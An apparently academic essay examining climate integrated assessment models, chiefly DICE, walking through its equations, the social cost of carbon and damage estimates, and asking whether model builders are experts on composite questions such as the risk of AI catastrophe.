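# Integrated assessment models of climate change as a precedent for expertise on AI catastrophe

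## Composite questions and integrated assessment models

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) of climate change are computer models that combine climate science with economics, and usually with some ethical assumptions, to estimate what warming will cost and how much is worth spending to prevent it. Their best-known product is the social cost of carbon, a dollar figure for the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Governments have used that figure to judge regulations for more than a decade, while economists and philosophers have argued over whether anyone knows enough to estimate it.

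No single discipline can determine how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide does. A climatologist can estimate how much the ton will warm the planet, and for how long, but is not trained to estimate what that warming does to harvests, coastal property or wages. An economist can say something about those effects, given the climatologist's estimate of the warming. Neither has special authority on how much a loss in 2100, to people not yet born, should count against a cost that people pay now. Moral philosophers have worked out the competing positions on that question, but most of them could not say how large the loss will be.

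A question of this sort is a *composite question*, meaning that its answer depends on several fields and specialists in any one of them cannot answer it alone. Many hard questions about the climate are not composite. For example, climate scientists can use their own methods to answer the hard question of how much the planet would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the economists Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) adopt the central value of 3.0 °C from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The question of what a ton of carbon dioxide costs the world is composite, because answering it requires that value and several answers from other fields. A *component expert* is a specialist in one of the fields on which a composite question depends, such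 as the climatologist in this case.

The closest published idea to a composite question is the "hybridized" question, which researchers answer by combining evidence and techniques from two or more fields. Ballantyne, a philosopher, and Dunning, a psychologist, raise it as a warning in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (2018). In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne defines a trespasser as a thinker who is competent in one field but passes judgment in another where he is not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, the Nobel laureate in chemistry who championed vitamin C against the view of medical experts. Pauling could have left the matter to physicians, but no single field's experts can answer the whole of a composite question, so anyone who does so with training in only one field is trespassing. Ballantyne concludes that thinkers in this position should be much more modest. An IAM seems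 to offer another way out, which is to take each part from its own specialists and combine the parts with equations.

### Two kinds of model under one name

Barrage and Nordhaus define IAMs as "approaches that integrate knowledge from two or more domains into a single framework". This definition is broad enough to include a model of crop yields under changing rainfall, or a theory worked out on paper without a computer. It also sets no standard for how well the knowledge must be integrated, which matters when assessing what the people who integrate it know.

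In climate research, the term "integrated assessment model" (IAM) covers two families of models with different purposes. Cost-benefit IAMs estimate the damage from warming in money and compare it with the cost of cutting emissions. The three most prominent are DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) and FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution). These models are small. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, counted 12 behavioral equations and about 240 lines of working code in the simplest version of DICE, and a run of a thousand simulated years took five seconds.

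Detailed energy-system models, also called process-based IAMs, represent fuels, power plants, land use and technologies individually. According to Nordhaus, the largest have as many as half a million variables. These models supply the emissions scenarios in IPCC reports. Typically, a user sets a temperature limit and the model calculates a way to meet it, including the investments and carbon prices involved. Many of these models do not estimate the cost of the warming itself, so their builders need not judge how bad three degrees would be. Critics dispute these models too, for instance over how much bioenergy the scenarios assume. But the dispute about expertise concerns the cost-benefit models, because only their builders offer an answer to the whole composite question.

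Analysts can use DICE in two ways. They can fix a policy, such as the pledges countries made under the Paris Agreement, and calculate its consequences, which Barrage and Nordhaus call policy evaluation. Or they can have the computer search for the policy that yields the most welfare over time, with welfare defined by a formula in the model. Barrage and Nordhaus call this optimization, and they designed DICE mainly for it. The model therefore combines a formula for welfare with the physics and the economics.

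The *social cost of carbon* (SCC) is the present value, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In principle, the modeler simulates the future twice, the second time with one extra ton emitted in a given year. The extra ton raises the temperature very slightly for a long time, the warming lowers economic output, and people have a little less to consume in every later year. The modeler then reduces each year's loss using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits shrink relative to present ones, and adds up the results. The total is the harm from one extra ton, not from climate change as a whole. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) lists climate science, economics and demography among the disciplines that contribute to such estimates.

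Regulators can use the SCC directly in cost-benefit tests. A rule that avoids emissions for less than the SCC per ton passes, and a more expensive one needs some other justification. Nordhaus cited a US Environmental Protection Agency calculation that regulations using the SCC had more than $1 trillion in benefits.

### From energy models to DICE

In 1973, before building his own model of the world, the Yale economist William Nordhaus published a critical review of *World Dynamics*, in which the engineer Jay Forrester had simulated population, resources and pollution together. According to Decker (2026), in *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)*, Nordhaus complained that Forrester had linked many variables in complicated ways and never tested the result against data, so that conjecture passed for fact. Critics have since made much the same complaint about Nordhaus's own models.

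Nordhaus began working on climate in the 1970s. Agrawal's *William Nordhaus* traces the first IAM to the time he spent with climate scientists at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. In a 1975 working paper, he asked whether people could control carbon dioxide. He opened a second paper, in 1977, by describing scientists as split between those who cry wolf about economic growth and those who deny that there are wolves. He wrote that this particular cry deserved to be taken very seriously. Lindau Nobel Mediatheque's *Climate Economics* reproduces the passage.

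The early climate models were energy-sector models with an emissions calculation attached. Nordhaus's first versions took the size of the economy as an outside input, so warming could not make anybody poorer. The economist Alan Manne then placed an energy system inside a full model of economic growth, and Nordhaus describes his later models as extending that approach to the carbon cycle and the climate. This work became DICE, which he began around 1990 and published in 1992. DICE treats a cut in emissions as an investment, in which people give up some consumption now and have more later because warming does less harm. RICE, a related model, divides the world into regions.

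The original DICE did not compute a social cost of carbon, because the concept came into climate economics later. When Barrage and Nordhaus reran the 1992 baseline, they got $18 a ton, compared with $61 in the 2023 version. Both figures are in 2019 dollars and assume that existing policies continue. They attribute the rise to changed views of damages, discount rates and output. People using the figure at a given date cannot tell whether it will change by that much again.

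In 2010 a working group of US government agencies adopted DICE, PAGE and FUND as the basis for an official SCC, which brought the models from journals into rulemaking. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024), the published version of their 2023 paper, calls DICE the most widely used IAM of climate change. Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer, for bringing climate change into the long-run analysis of the economy. The Nobel committee honored him for joining fields that others had kept apart, and this did not amount to endorsing his estimates of the SCC.

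### What sort of answer a model gives

Much of the argument over IAMs depends on the distinction between conditional and unconditional answers. A *conditional answer* states what the result would be if the stated inputs were right. For example, Barrage and Nordhaus report that the SCC in DICE for a ton emitted in 2020 is $33 at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $87 at 3 percent and $429 at 1 percent. These figures do not contradict each other, and a reader can accept all three without a view on what a ton really costs.

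Someone who gives an *unconditional answer* states a result and vouches for the inputs. "A ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 costs the world $53" is an unconditional answer if the speaker is ready to defend everything behind the figure, including the discount rate and the assumption that the world follows the best available policy. (The $53 in the DICE paper comes from a scenario with that policy.) An unconditional answer can be imprecise. In 2017, according to his obituary in Business Standard, Nordhaus put the best carbon tax at $30 a ton but conceded that the right figure could be anywhere between $6 and $93. He was still vouching for the inputs, though he allowed that they might be some way off.

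Modelers agree far more readily on conditional answers than on unconditional ones. Rennert and colleagues built a separate model, GIVE, with new projections of population and growth and new damage estimates. Their preferred figure is $185 a ton, compared with $53 from DICE. Most of this gap comes from the discount rate, since they used a near-term rate of 2 percent, and at 2 percent the DICE figure is $170. The other inputs are not settled. Even with the discounting approach already chosen, the range that Rennert and colleagues report around their own estimate runs from $44 to $413.

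### The argument for the modeler's expertise

The case for treating the builders of IAMs as authorities on what carbon costs can be put in three steps.

1. Component experts exist: some people know about warming, others about output, others about what we owe to later generations.
2. A formal model joins what they know.
3. So whoever builds or runs the model is an expert on the whole question.

Climate science lends this some support. It covers atmospheric science, oceanography, glaciology and more, and most people regard those who combine these fields in large simulations of the atmosphere and ocean as experts on the climate, not merely on its parts. These modelers have also tested the combination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* describes a standard experiment in which each modeling group runs its model on twentieth-century conditions and compares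 the output with the recorded climate. Philosophers dispute how much a match confirms. But economists cannot make the equivalent comparison for the world economy after three degrees of warming, because that economy has never existed. Whether IAM builders have some substitute depends on their track records and on outside checks.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises. A field can have real experts who cannot supply the input the model needs. Barrage and Nordhaus, who have to write down a damage equation, call damages the thorniest issue in the economics of climate change. The problem in ethics is different. Philosophers know the arguments about future generations very well but have no agreed procedure for showing which of them is right.

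Combining climate science and economics in one model also loses detail. Full climate models are much too complex to fit inside an economic model, so DICE uses a few short equations instead. A climatologist can check whether those equations are a fair summary. It is less clear who should check the link from temperature to income, which falls between the two fields.

The phrase "builds or runs" includes people who may know little about the climate. The DICE code is public, and a good personal computer can run eleven scenarios over five hundred years in twelve seconds. Someone who has never opened a book on climatology can produce an SCC in a morning, and it would be strange if that made her an expert on anything. If the model's builder is an expert, it must be because of what he knew when he decided what to put in and what to leave out.

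The conclusion also conflates expertise on conditional answers with expertise on unconditional ones. A person who knows DICE well can say how far the SCC moves when the damage estimate doubles or the discount rate falls by a percentage point, and neither the climatologist nor the philosopher can. Defenders of IAMs have good reason to insist on the value of this conditional expertise. But a regulator who must enter one figure in a cost-benefit table needs an unconditional answer. Critics reply that the figure mostly reflects the modelers' inputs, and knowing how a model behaves does not by itself show that its inputs are right.

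The same inference matters for AI catastrophe, meaning harm caused by AI on a global scale, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. How likely that is depends on how quickly AI systems gain abilities, whether engineers can keep them under control, how firms and states compete, and what governments do when something goes wrong. Computer scientists, economists and political scientists each have expertise in part of this, but none of them has expertise in all of it. Researchers have started to build formal models that combine these factors into a probability or a recommendation. If the three-step argument is sound, policymakers should treat the builders of those models as experts on AI catastrophe and give their numbers the weight that expert testimony usually gets. If the argument fails even for climate, where the physics is long established and the models have been criticized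 for more than thirty years, then a probability of AI catastrophe from a formal model deserves no more trust than the guesses that went into it, however carefully the modelers combined them.

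## How DICE gets from emissions to a price

To judge whether a formal model adds anything to the guesses that go into it, we have to look at what its equations do with those guesses. DICE is small enough to follow all the way through. In each five-year step from 2020, a few equations turn economic output into emissions, emissions into warming, and warming into lost output. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) uses DICE as the prototype for integrated assessment models because it is fairly simple and still has all the usual parts.

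### From output to emissions

The chain starts with gross output, the value of everything the world produces in a year before climate change or climate policy takes anything away:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital, such as machines and buildings. L is population, which stands in for the labor force, and A is productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of capital and labor. The equation is a standard one from growth economics. With these exponents, 10 percent more capital raises output by about 3 percent.

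Barrage and Nordhaus take population from United Nations projections, in which it grows from 7.75 billion in 2020 toward a limit of 10.8 billion. Productivity follows a path based on economists' long-run forecasts. Climate change doesn't affect either path in the model, so the population in 2150 is the same however hot the world gets. Demographers are much less certain about future population than a single path implies. In *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) rebuilt an earlier version of DICE using 10,000 population projections, which they extended to 2500. The median peaks at 11.2 billion in 2116 and falls to 4.9 billion by 2500, when the individual projections range from 200 million to 200 billion. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that many of the long-range projections in DICE rest on "very thin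 evidence".

Emissions follow from output:

E = (σ × Y + land use + other gases) × (1 − μ)

σ (sigma) is the carbon intensity of the economy, which is 0.29 tons of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output in 2020. It falls at first by 1.5 percent a year even without policy, as economies come to use less fossil fuel per dollar of output. The next two terms cover deforestation and other land use, and gases such as methane. μ (mu) is the share of emissions that policy prevents. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at about 5 percent under current policies, equivalent to a worldwide carbon price of $6 a ton. Because output grows faster than σ falls, carbon dioxide emissions under those policies rise from 43 billion tons in 2020 to 90 billion in 2100.

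### From emissions to temperature

The next three steps come from the natural sciences. Carbon dioxide leaves the air at several speeds, as plants and the ocean surface take some of it up within years and the deep ocean takes centuries. To imitate this, DICE-2023 uses an adapted version of FaIR, a small climate model whose parameters come from much larger ones. It divides each year's emissions among four reservoirs, and for each of them

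change in R = s × E − R / (α × τ)

where R is the carbon in the reservoir, s is the share of new emissions that enters it, and τ (tau) is the time the carbon takes to drain away. In the values that Smith and colleagues list for FaIR, 22 percent of every emission goes into a reservoir that in effect never drains. Another 22 percent drains with a time constant of 394 years, 28 percent with one of 37 years, and the last 28 percent with one of about four. The four reservoirs together make up the extra carbon in the atmosphere. They do not correspond to real places, and under heavy carbon removal their contents can even go negative.

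The remaining symbol, α (alpha), multiplies every draining time. Oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of new emissions when they have already taken up a lot of carbon and the planet is warmer, so α rises with both. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of full carbon-cycle models in which 30 percent of a 100-billion-ton pulse of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse fifty times as large. Critics faulted earlier versions of DICE for leaving out this saturation, among other problems with the climate equations. The new module matches the historical record and small pulses well but the very large pulse poorly.

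Carbon in the air then traps heat. Physicists measure the effect as radiative forcing, in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / 588) + forcing from other gases and sources

M is the carbon in the atmosphere in billions of tons, and 588 is its level before industrialization. Each doubling of M therefore adds 3.93 watts, but takes twice as much carbon as the doubling before it. So the more carbon dioxide the air already holds, the less heat an additional ton traps.

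Finally, forcing warms the planet with a delay, which DICE represents with two boxes. Each box moves toward a temperature proportional to the forcing, with a time constant of 4 years for the fast box and 236 years for the slow one, and global warming is the sum of the two. If carbon dioxide permanently doubles, the fast box eventually contributes 3.93 × 0.44, or 1.7 °C, and the slow box 3.93 × 0.324, or 1.3 °C. The total is the 3.0 °C that Barrage and Nordhaus take from the IPCC. In each five-year step, the fast box closes about 70 percent of the remaining gap to its final temperature and the slow box about 2 percent, so much of the warming from a lasting rise in carbon dioxide affects people born after the rise begins.

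### Back to the economy

Warming and climate policy both take a share of gross output, and what remains is net output, Q:

Q = (1 − Ω) × (1 − Λ) × Y

The damage function, Ω (omega), is the fraction of output lost to warming. It equals 0.003467 × T², where T is the warming in °C. At 3 °C the loss is 3.1 percent of output. Barrage and Nordhaus based this figure on published studies and their own judgment. Because the temperature is squared, each further degree reduces output by more than the last.

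The cost of cutting emissions, Λ (lambda), is θ × μ^2.6, where θ (theta) is the share of output it would take to eliminate all emissions. θ was 11 percent in 2020 and falls to 2.7 percent by 2100. The exponent makes each further cut more expensive than the last. At 2020 costs, preventing half of all emissions takes 1.8 percent of output, and preventing the other half takes five times as much. Barrage and Nordhaus rely on energy specialists for θ, which they derive from the detailed energy-system models described earlier. Those models imply a price of $515 a ton in 2050 for a technology able to replace all fossil fuels, which is high compared with some estimates for renewable power or carbon capture.

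People consume part of net output and invest the rest, which adds to the next period's capital. Climate damage lowers net output, so people invest less, and later capital, gross output and emissions are lower than they would have been. This feedback does very little to slow emissions in DICE. Emissions depend on gross output, which damage does not directly reduce, and a capital stock 5 percent smaller lowers gross output by only 1.5 percent.

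### What the computer maximizes

To search for the best policy, DICE also needs a measure of better and worse:

W = the sum, over all periods, of L × U(c) / (1 + ρ)^t

Here c is consumption per person, U(c) is the wellbeing it brings, and t is the number of years since the start. Wellbeing rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less. Barrage and Nordhaus set the parameter for how quickly this gain shrinks at 1.5, which means an extra dollar adds only 35 percent as much wellbeing for someone who consumes twice as much. The pure rate of time preference, ρ (rho), is the part of the discount rate that gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later. They set it at 1 percent a year. The form of W comes from welfare economics and moral philosophy, but Barrage and Nordhaus chose both parameters to agree with market interest rates.

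The computer then looks for the share of output to invest and the share of emissions to prevent in each period that together make W as large as possible. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, which uses an earlier version of DICE, describes the choice as a division of income among consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The planner in the model makes this choice with perfect foresight, which no government has. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* says of another early version that the decisions rest on full knowledge of what cutting emissions will cost in future and how much harm each level of warming will do.

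The best policy cuts emissions until preventing one more ton would cost as much as the harm that ton would do. If preventing a ton costs $40 and the ton would do $60 of harm, it is worth preventing. The harm from the next ton is the SCC, so a tax equal to the SCC would bring about the right amount of abatement, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note, provided that some emissions are left to cut. The rule holds only when no other limit restricts the policy. Barrage and Nordhaus start the optimal policy in 2025 and do not let the share of emissions prevented rise by more than 12 percentage points in five years. In their optimal run, the carbon price for 2020 is therefore $6, although the SCC for that year is $53.

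Barrage and Nordhaus say that maximizing welfare in DICE can be read in two ways: as a description of how competitive markets behave, or as a way to compare policies by the welfare they produce. On the first reading, the welfare function is an economic claim, and a poor fit with real markets would be evidence against it. On the second, it is a moral claim that market data cannot settle. Barrage and Nordhaus add that they are not defending the existing distribution of income, just as a marine biologist does not pass judgment on what whales eat. But a regulator who acts on the social cost of carbon (SCC) is using the second reading.

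### One more ton

The SCC compares two small changes in W:

SCC = (loss of W from one more ton emitted) / (gain in W from one more dollar consumed)

The top line is in units of welfare per ton and the bottom line in units of welfare per dollar, so the units of welfare cancel and leave dollars per ton. Both changes refer to the same year. Nobody needs to know what a unit of welfare is, only how W ranks one gain against another. For a ton emitted in 2020 under current policies, the calculation runs like this:

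1. The modeler adds one ton of carbon dioxide, which contains about 0.27 tons of carbon, to the emissions of 2020.
2. The carbon enters the four reservoirs. With α at 1, about 68 percent of it is still in the air after ten years and 41 percent after a hundred.
3. The extra carbon adds to radiative forcing, and the effect per ton shrinks as the rest of the world's emissions accumulate around it.
4. The fast box warms within a few years and the slow box over centuries. Rough arithmetic with these parameters puts the extra warming in 2100 at a quarter of a trillionth of a degree.
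5. The damage function turns that into money. By 2100 the world is already 3.8 °C warmer, and at that point a further degree would cost 2.6 percent of output per year. With output near $774 trillion, the ton's share of the loss comes to about $5 in that one year.
6. People invest slightly less because of the loss, so later output is a little smaller too.
7. The welfare function gives the $5 a low weight, partly because people in 2100 are much richer and partly because of ρ. At the average discount rate in the model, 3.9 percent a year, it counts for about 24 cents in 2020.
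8. The modeler adds up the weighted losses for every year in the model and expresses the total in dollars of 2020 consumption.

The total is $61. The fifth step links climate science to economics, and it isn't obvious which field is responsible for it. In the seventh step, a single multiplication reduces the loss by 95 percent.

### The results in two versions

If current policies continue, the world in DICE-2023 is 3.8 °C warmer in 2100 than in 1765 and loses 5.0 percent of its output to climate damage that year. In the cost-benefit optimum, warming reaches 2.7 °C and the loss is 2.6 percent. In that run, governments prevent 40 percent of emissions by 2050 and 76 percent by 2100, with every country taking part.

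The SCC of the same ton differs between these runs because each run assumes a different future climate policy. It is $61 under current policy and $53 in the optimum, where the world is cooler and one more ton does less harm. When Barrage and Nordhaus require the model to stay below 2 °C, the SCC rises to $85, even though the world is cooler still. The strict limit works like a damage function that rises very steeply at 2 °C, so the SCC now includes the cost of keeping to the limit.

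The optimal policy is worth $107 trillion more than current policy, in present value. That is a little less than one year's world output, but only 1.7 percent of the total value of consumption over the whole model run. Holding warming to 2 °C instead of following the optimal policy would cost $24 trillion, or about 0.4 percent of that total. Barrage and Nordhaus remark that the hill of wealth is flat at the top. Policies that differ by more than half a degree of warming in 2100 therefore have almost the same value, and a modest error in the costs or damages could change which ranks higher.

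These figures come from a working paper that had not gone through peer review. Barrage and Nordhaus labeled the model "beta3", called its damage function preliminary, and warned that few people had used or reviewed the new carbon cycle. The version they published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in March 2024 has the same structure but somewhat different results.

| Result | Working paper, 2023 | PNAS, 2024 |
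|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100, current policy | 3.8 °C | 3.6 °C |
| Warming by 2100, cost-benefit optimum | 2.7 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Output lost in 2100, current policy | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Output lost in 2100, cost-benefit optimum | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| SCC for 2020, current policy | $61 | $66 |
| SCC for 2020, cost-benefit optimum | $53 | $50 |
| Gain from the optimum over current policy | $107 trillion | $120 trillion |

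The main change is in discounting. The published model adjusts the discount rate for uncertainty about future growth and for the riskiness of climate investments, which Barrage and Nordhaus assume to be half as exposed to economic fluctuations as an average investment. They concede that the evidence for the second adjustment is thin. They also assume that the carbon price under current policy grows by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent. Current policy then prevents 22 percent of emissions in 2100, up from 10 percent, which helps to explain the cooler baseline. The published model also has a separate equation for gases other than carbon dioxide. Finally, the published paper corrects a wording error in the working paper, which had described the slow temperature box as the surface and the fast one as the deep ocean.

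Outsiders can reproduce most of the published output. DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results*, the test page of an independent version in another programming language, compares its figures with those in the official manual. Temperatures, concentrations and emissions agree almost to the last printed digit, as does the SCC for 2025 and 2050. For 2020, the independent code gives an SCC of $9 in the optimum, against the official $50, and its developer lists this as still to be checked. Since the later years match, the likely cause is an error in how the independent code handles the first period. The comparison shows that the official results follow from the published equations, but it does not test the inputs.

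### What joining the parts adds, and what it drops

DICE uses a single path of output to drive emissions, set the size of the economy exposed to damage, and determine how rich the people who bear the damage are. If a ministry commissioned separate reports instead, its economists might forecast rapid growth while its climatologists worked from an emissions scenario for a poorer world and a third team expressed damages as a share of some other forecast of output. Even if each report were competent, their results could not be combined, so the ministry could not use them to work out whether faster growth raises or lowers the SCC. Faster growth raises it by causing more warming and putting more output at risk, but also lowers it because the people who bear the losses are richer and each dollar lost counts for less.

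The model also lets one part respond to another. Emissions respond weakly to climate damage itself, as the exponent on capital showed, but strongly through policy. When policy is set by weighing damages against the cost of preventing them, carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are about 25 billion tons instead of 90 billion. To be compared, damages and costs have to be in the same unit, and DICE uses dollars of consumption. Barrage and Nordhaus define consumption broadly enough to include health, leisure and the services that nature provides. The equations don't supply a dollar value for an illness or a lost forest, so someone has to assign one before the loss can enter the damage function.

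A model this small leaves out much of the world. DICE has only one good, so a dollar's worth of lost grain is the same loss as a dollar's worth of lost software, and the model cannot represent a world that is short of food but rich in everything else. It also has only one region, in which everyone consumes the global average. By DICE's own welfare function, a dollar lost by someone who consumes a tenth of the average matters about thirty times as much as a dollar lost by an average person. But the model has no poor people in it, so it counts a loss that falls mainly on them as if everyone shared it. RICE, the regional version, partly fixes this.

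In DICE, technology improves on a schedule that policy cannot change, so a carbon tax leads people to use more clean energy but not to invent cheaper kinds. Barrage and Nordhaus call the evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulations overwhelming, but they leave the response out because economists understand it poorly and it makes the model hard to solve. On its own, this omission probably makes DICE overestimate the cost of deep emissions cuts. DICE also assumes that every country adopts the same carbon price, which makes it underestimate that cost. Barrage and Nordhaus say they know the direction of this second error but not its size.

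They defend these simplifications by arguing that a model should be judged by the question it is used to answer. An exact model of the world would be impossible to build and, for many purposes, less useful than a simplified one. This is a good defense when someone uses DICE to see how consumption today trades off against consumption in a century, but a weaker one when a regulator enters the model's $53 figure in a cost-benefit table, because the missing regions and the fixed technology could each change that figure.

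## Where the damage estimate comes from

In DICE, warming makes people poorer only through the damage function, Ω = 0.003467 × T², where Ω is the fraction of output lost and T is warming in °C. The coefficient is the only number in the formula that the modelers had to estimate. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that there is no damage without warming and that damage rises with the square of temperature, so the loss at one temperature determines the whole curve. They put the loss at 3.12 percent of output at 3 °C, and dividing 3.12 percent by 3² gives 0.003467. The curve implies that the world was already losing 0.5 percent of output in 2020, at 1.25 °C, and that it would lose 5.5 percent at 4 °C.

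The equation also leaves out some kinds of harm. Damage in a given year depends only on that year's temperature. A world that warms by 2 °C in fifty years loses the same share of output as one that takes three centuries, although people would have far less time to adjust. Sea level keeps rising long after the temperature has settled, and the equation captures this only indirectly, if at all. Because the equation treats damage as a fixed share of output at each temperature, a world that is four times as rich loses four times as much.

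### What makes up the 3.12 percent

Barrage and Nordhaus reached 3.12 percent by adding three figures. They synthesized the largest, 1.62 percent, from published studies of global damage, mainly ones that Piontek and colleagues reviewed in 2021. Researchers can vouch for what they observed, such as harvests or output in hot years, but the damage at 3 °C is extrapolated from those observations. Barrage and Nordhaus also had to decide how to combine the studies' results. They warn that the studies generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.

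Another 1 percent comes from a single study of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Dietz and three other economists estimated this cost with a simulation model, because there is no record of what such changes cost a modern economy.

The last 0.5 percent is Barrage and Nordhaus's own opinion, which they label a "judgmental adjustment". It covers harms that nobody has reliably quantified, uncertainty in general, and recent research that their synthesis does not reflect. Half a percent of the output that DICE projects for 2100 is almost $4 trillion, and the adjustment accounts for roughly $8 of the $53 social cost of carbon.

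Nordhaus had earlier made a similar allowance in the 2013 version of DICE, where he added 25 percent to other researchers' monetary estimates of damage. He said this agreed with other studies, citing work by the builders of PAGE and FUND, but he also called it largely a matter of judgment. Some allowance is reasonable, because leaving it out would assume that the omitted harms cost nothing. But no field has specialists in estimating the total cost of harms that have not yet been measured.

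### Three ways to estimate damage

The oldest method is to estimate what warming does to each sector, such as farming, coastal property and energy use, put a price on each effect and add them up. *Assessing Climate Change Risks* (Fisher and Hanemann 1993) examines an early example, which Nordhaus published in 1991 using estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Nordhaus estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the United States about $6 billion a year, or a quarter of one percent of its output. Lost land and coastal defenses made up $5.3 billion of that. Agriculture added less than $0.5 billion, but the EPA's four estimates for farming ranged from a loss of $33.6 billion to a gain of $10.6 billion, depending on the climate model and on whether they counted the benefit to crops of extra carbon dioxide.

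The EPA's researchers had left out water supply, human health, ecosystems and most infrastructure. Fisher and Hanemann presumed this was partly because the researchers had no suitable economic models for these, and saw a temptation to "play up the importance of what you can measure". They also questioned how the researchers had valued the land. The EPA's consultants counted the loss of a $100,000 shorefront lot as the loss of a $50,000 inland lot, because the lot behind it would become the new shorefront. This is correct if everyone moves back one lot, but people may not. Fisher and Hanemann pointed to the hills above Berkeley and Oakland, where residents had rebuilt on the same sites after each of about half a dozen fires since 1930.

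Some later researchers put the sector effects into a model of the whole economy, in which a failed harvest in one country raises food prices in another. This captures knock-on effects, but damage to any sector they leave out still counts as zero.

Other researchers compare warm places with cold ones instead of working from the list. They relate income, living costs or reported happiness to climate across many countries, and assume that a country that warms by 3 °C will come to resemble one that is already that much warmer. People in hot countries have had generations to adapt, so the comparison includes the benefits of adaptation. But hot and cold countries also differ in their history, institutions and trade, and a researcher who does not control for these differences will attribute their effects to the heat. The comparison also omits harms that no country has suffered yet and the cost of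 moving from one climate to another.

A more recent method compares the same country's or region's output in hot and cool years, so that permanent features such as geography don't bias the comparison. Its weakness is that one hot year can have different effects from a century of warming. Farmers who cannot switch crops within a season may do so over a decade, in which case the yearly data overstate the long-run harm. The data can also understate it, because a reservoir that gets a town through one dry year would run out over twenty.

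Much also depends on whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth. Suppose that a hot year costs a country 1 percent of output. If the country recovers fully the next year, after fifty hot years it is only 1 percent poorer than it would have been. If each hot year instead takes 1 percent off all later output, the losses compound, and after fifty years the country is almost 40 percent poorer. Short records make these two cases hard to tell apart. Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, rejects models in which the temperature itself affects growth as inconsistent with climate research, but accepts in principle models in which a change in temperature affects growth.

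### Combining the estimates

Most studies cover only some harms or some regions, so modelers rely on surveys. For the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus used a 2009 survey by Richard Tol, who built FUND. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) tried to replicate that survey in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change* and found that 7 of its 14 estimates were wrong or impossible to reproduce. They found the same problems with 10 of the 21 estimates in a longer, corrected list that Tol had published in 2014. Some of the original papers gave no clear global figure, so careful readers could differ. Other cases were plain mistakes. For one paper based on PAGE, Tol first listed a gain of 0.9 percent and then a loss of 0.9 percent, and Nordhaus and Moffat could confirm neither.

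Nordhaus and Moffat then built their own list. A keyword search produced almost 1,700 papers, but only 11 had enough information to calculate global damage. With Tol's list and some additions, they arrived at 36 usable estimates from 27 studies. Nine of the estimates were output from three other IAMs (FUND, PAGE and WITCH). The builders of those models had already had to choose their own damage functions, so Nordhaus and Moffat were partly calibrating one model with the assumptions of others.

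Nordhaus and Moffat gave each estimate a weight between 0 and 1, based on their own judgment of its quality. A 2006 paper by Nordhaus, which compares output across places and implies a loss of 1.05 percent at 3 °C, received full weight. A study of climate and happiness by Maddison and Rehdanz, which by Nordhaus and Moffat's calculation implies a loss of 17.8 percent at 4 °C, received 0.1. Nordhaus was an author of two of the five estimates with full weight, which looks bad, but he and Moffat published a reason for every weight and report that the weights made little difference. Overall, the weighted calculations gave larger damages than the unweighted ones.

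The survey's preferred result was a loss of 1.63 percent of income at 3 °C, which the 25 percent allowance for omissions raised to 2.04 percent. The margin of error, plus or minus 2.21 percentage points, was larger than the estimate. Barrage and Nordhaus describe their own 1.62 percent as an increase from 1.22 percent in the previous version of DICE, which they say was based on this survey. But the survey's figure was already 1.63 percent, so it is unclear how much the newer studies changed the estimate.

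In the same year, the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner used a similar technique and reached a far higher figure. They argued that many published estimates were updates or copies of earlier ones, so a few old and mostly low values had been counted several times. After they dropped the duplicates, 26 estimates from 20 studies remained. For warming of up to 4 °C, this step alone almost doubled their estimate of non-catastrophic damage. Barrage and Nordhaus take a loss of 9 percent at 3 °C as a reasonable middle value from Howard and Sterner's preferred results. They ran DICE with that figure in place of their own 3.12 percent and left the other inputs unchanged.

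| Result in the cost-benefit optimum | 3.1% loss at 3 °C | 9% loss at 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| SCC for 2020 | $53 | $132 |
| Carbon price in 2040 | $90 | $176 |
| Emissions prevented in 2050 | 40% | 67% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | 25 billion tons | 0 |
| Warming in 2100 | 2.7 °C | 1.9 °C |

With DICE's usual damage function, holding warming to 2 °C leaves the world better off than current policy but worse off than the cost-benefit optimum. With Howard and Sterner's figure, the optimum stays below 2 °C in 2100. A government using DICE to decide whether a 2 °C target is too strict would therefore get opposite answers depending on which survey of the literature the modelers trusted.

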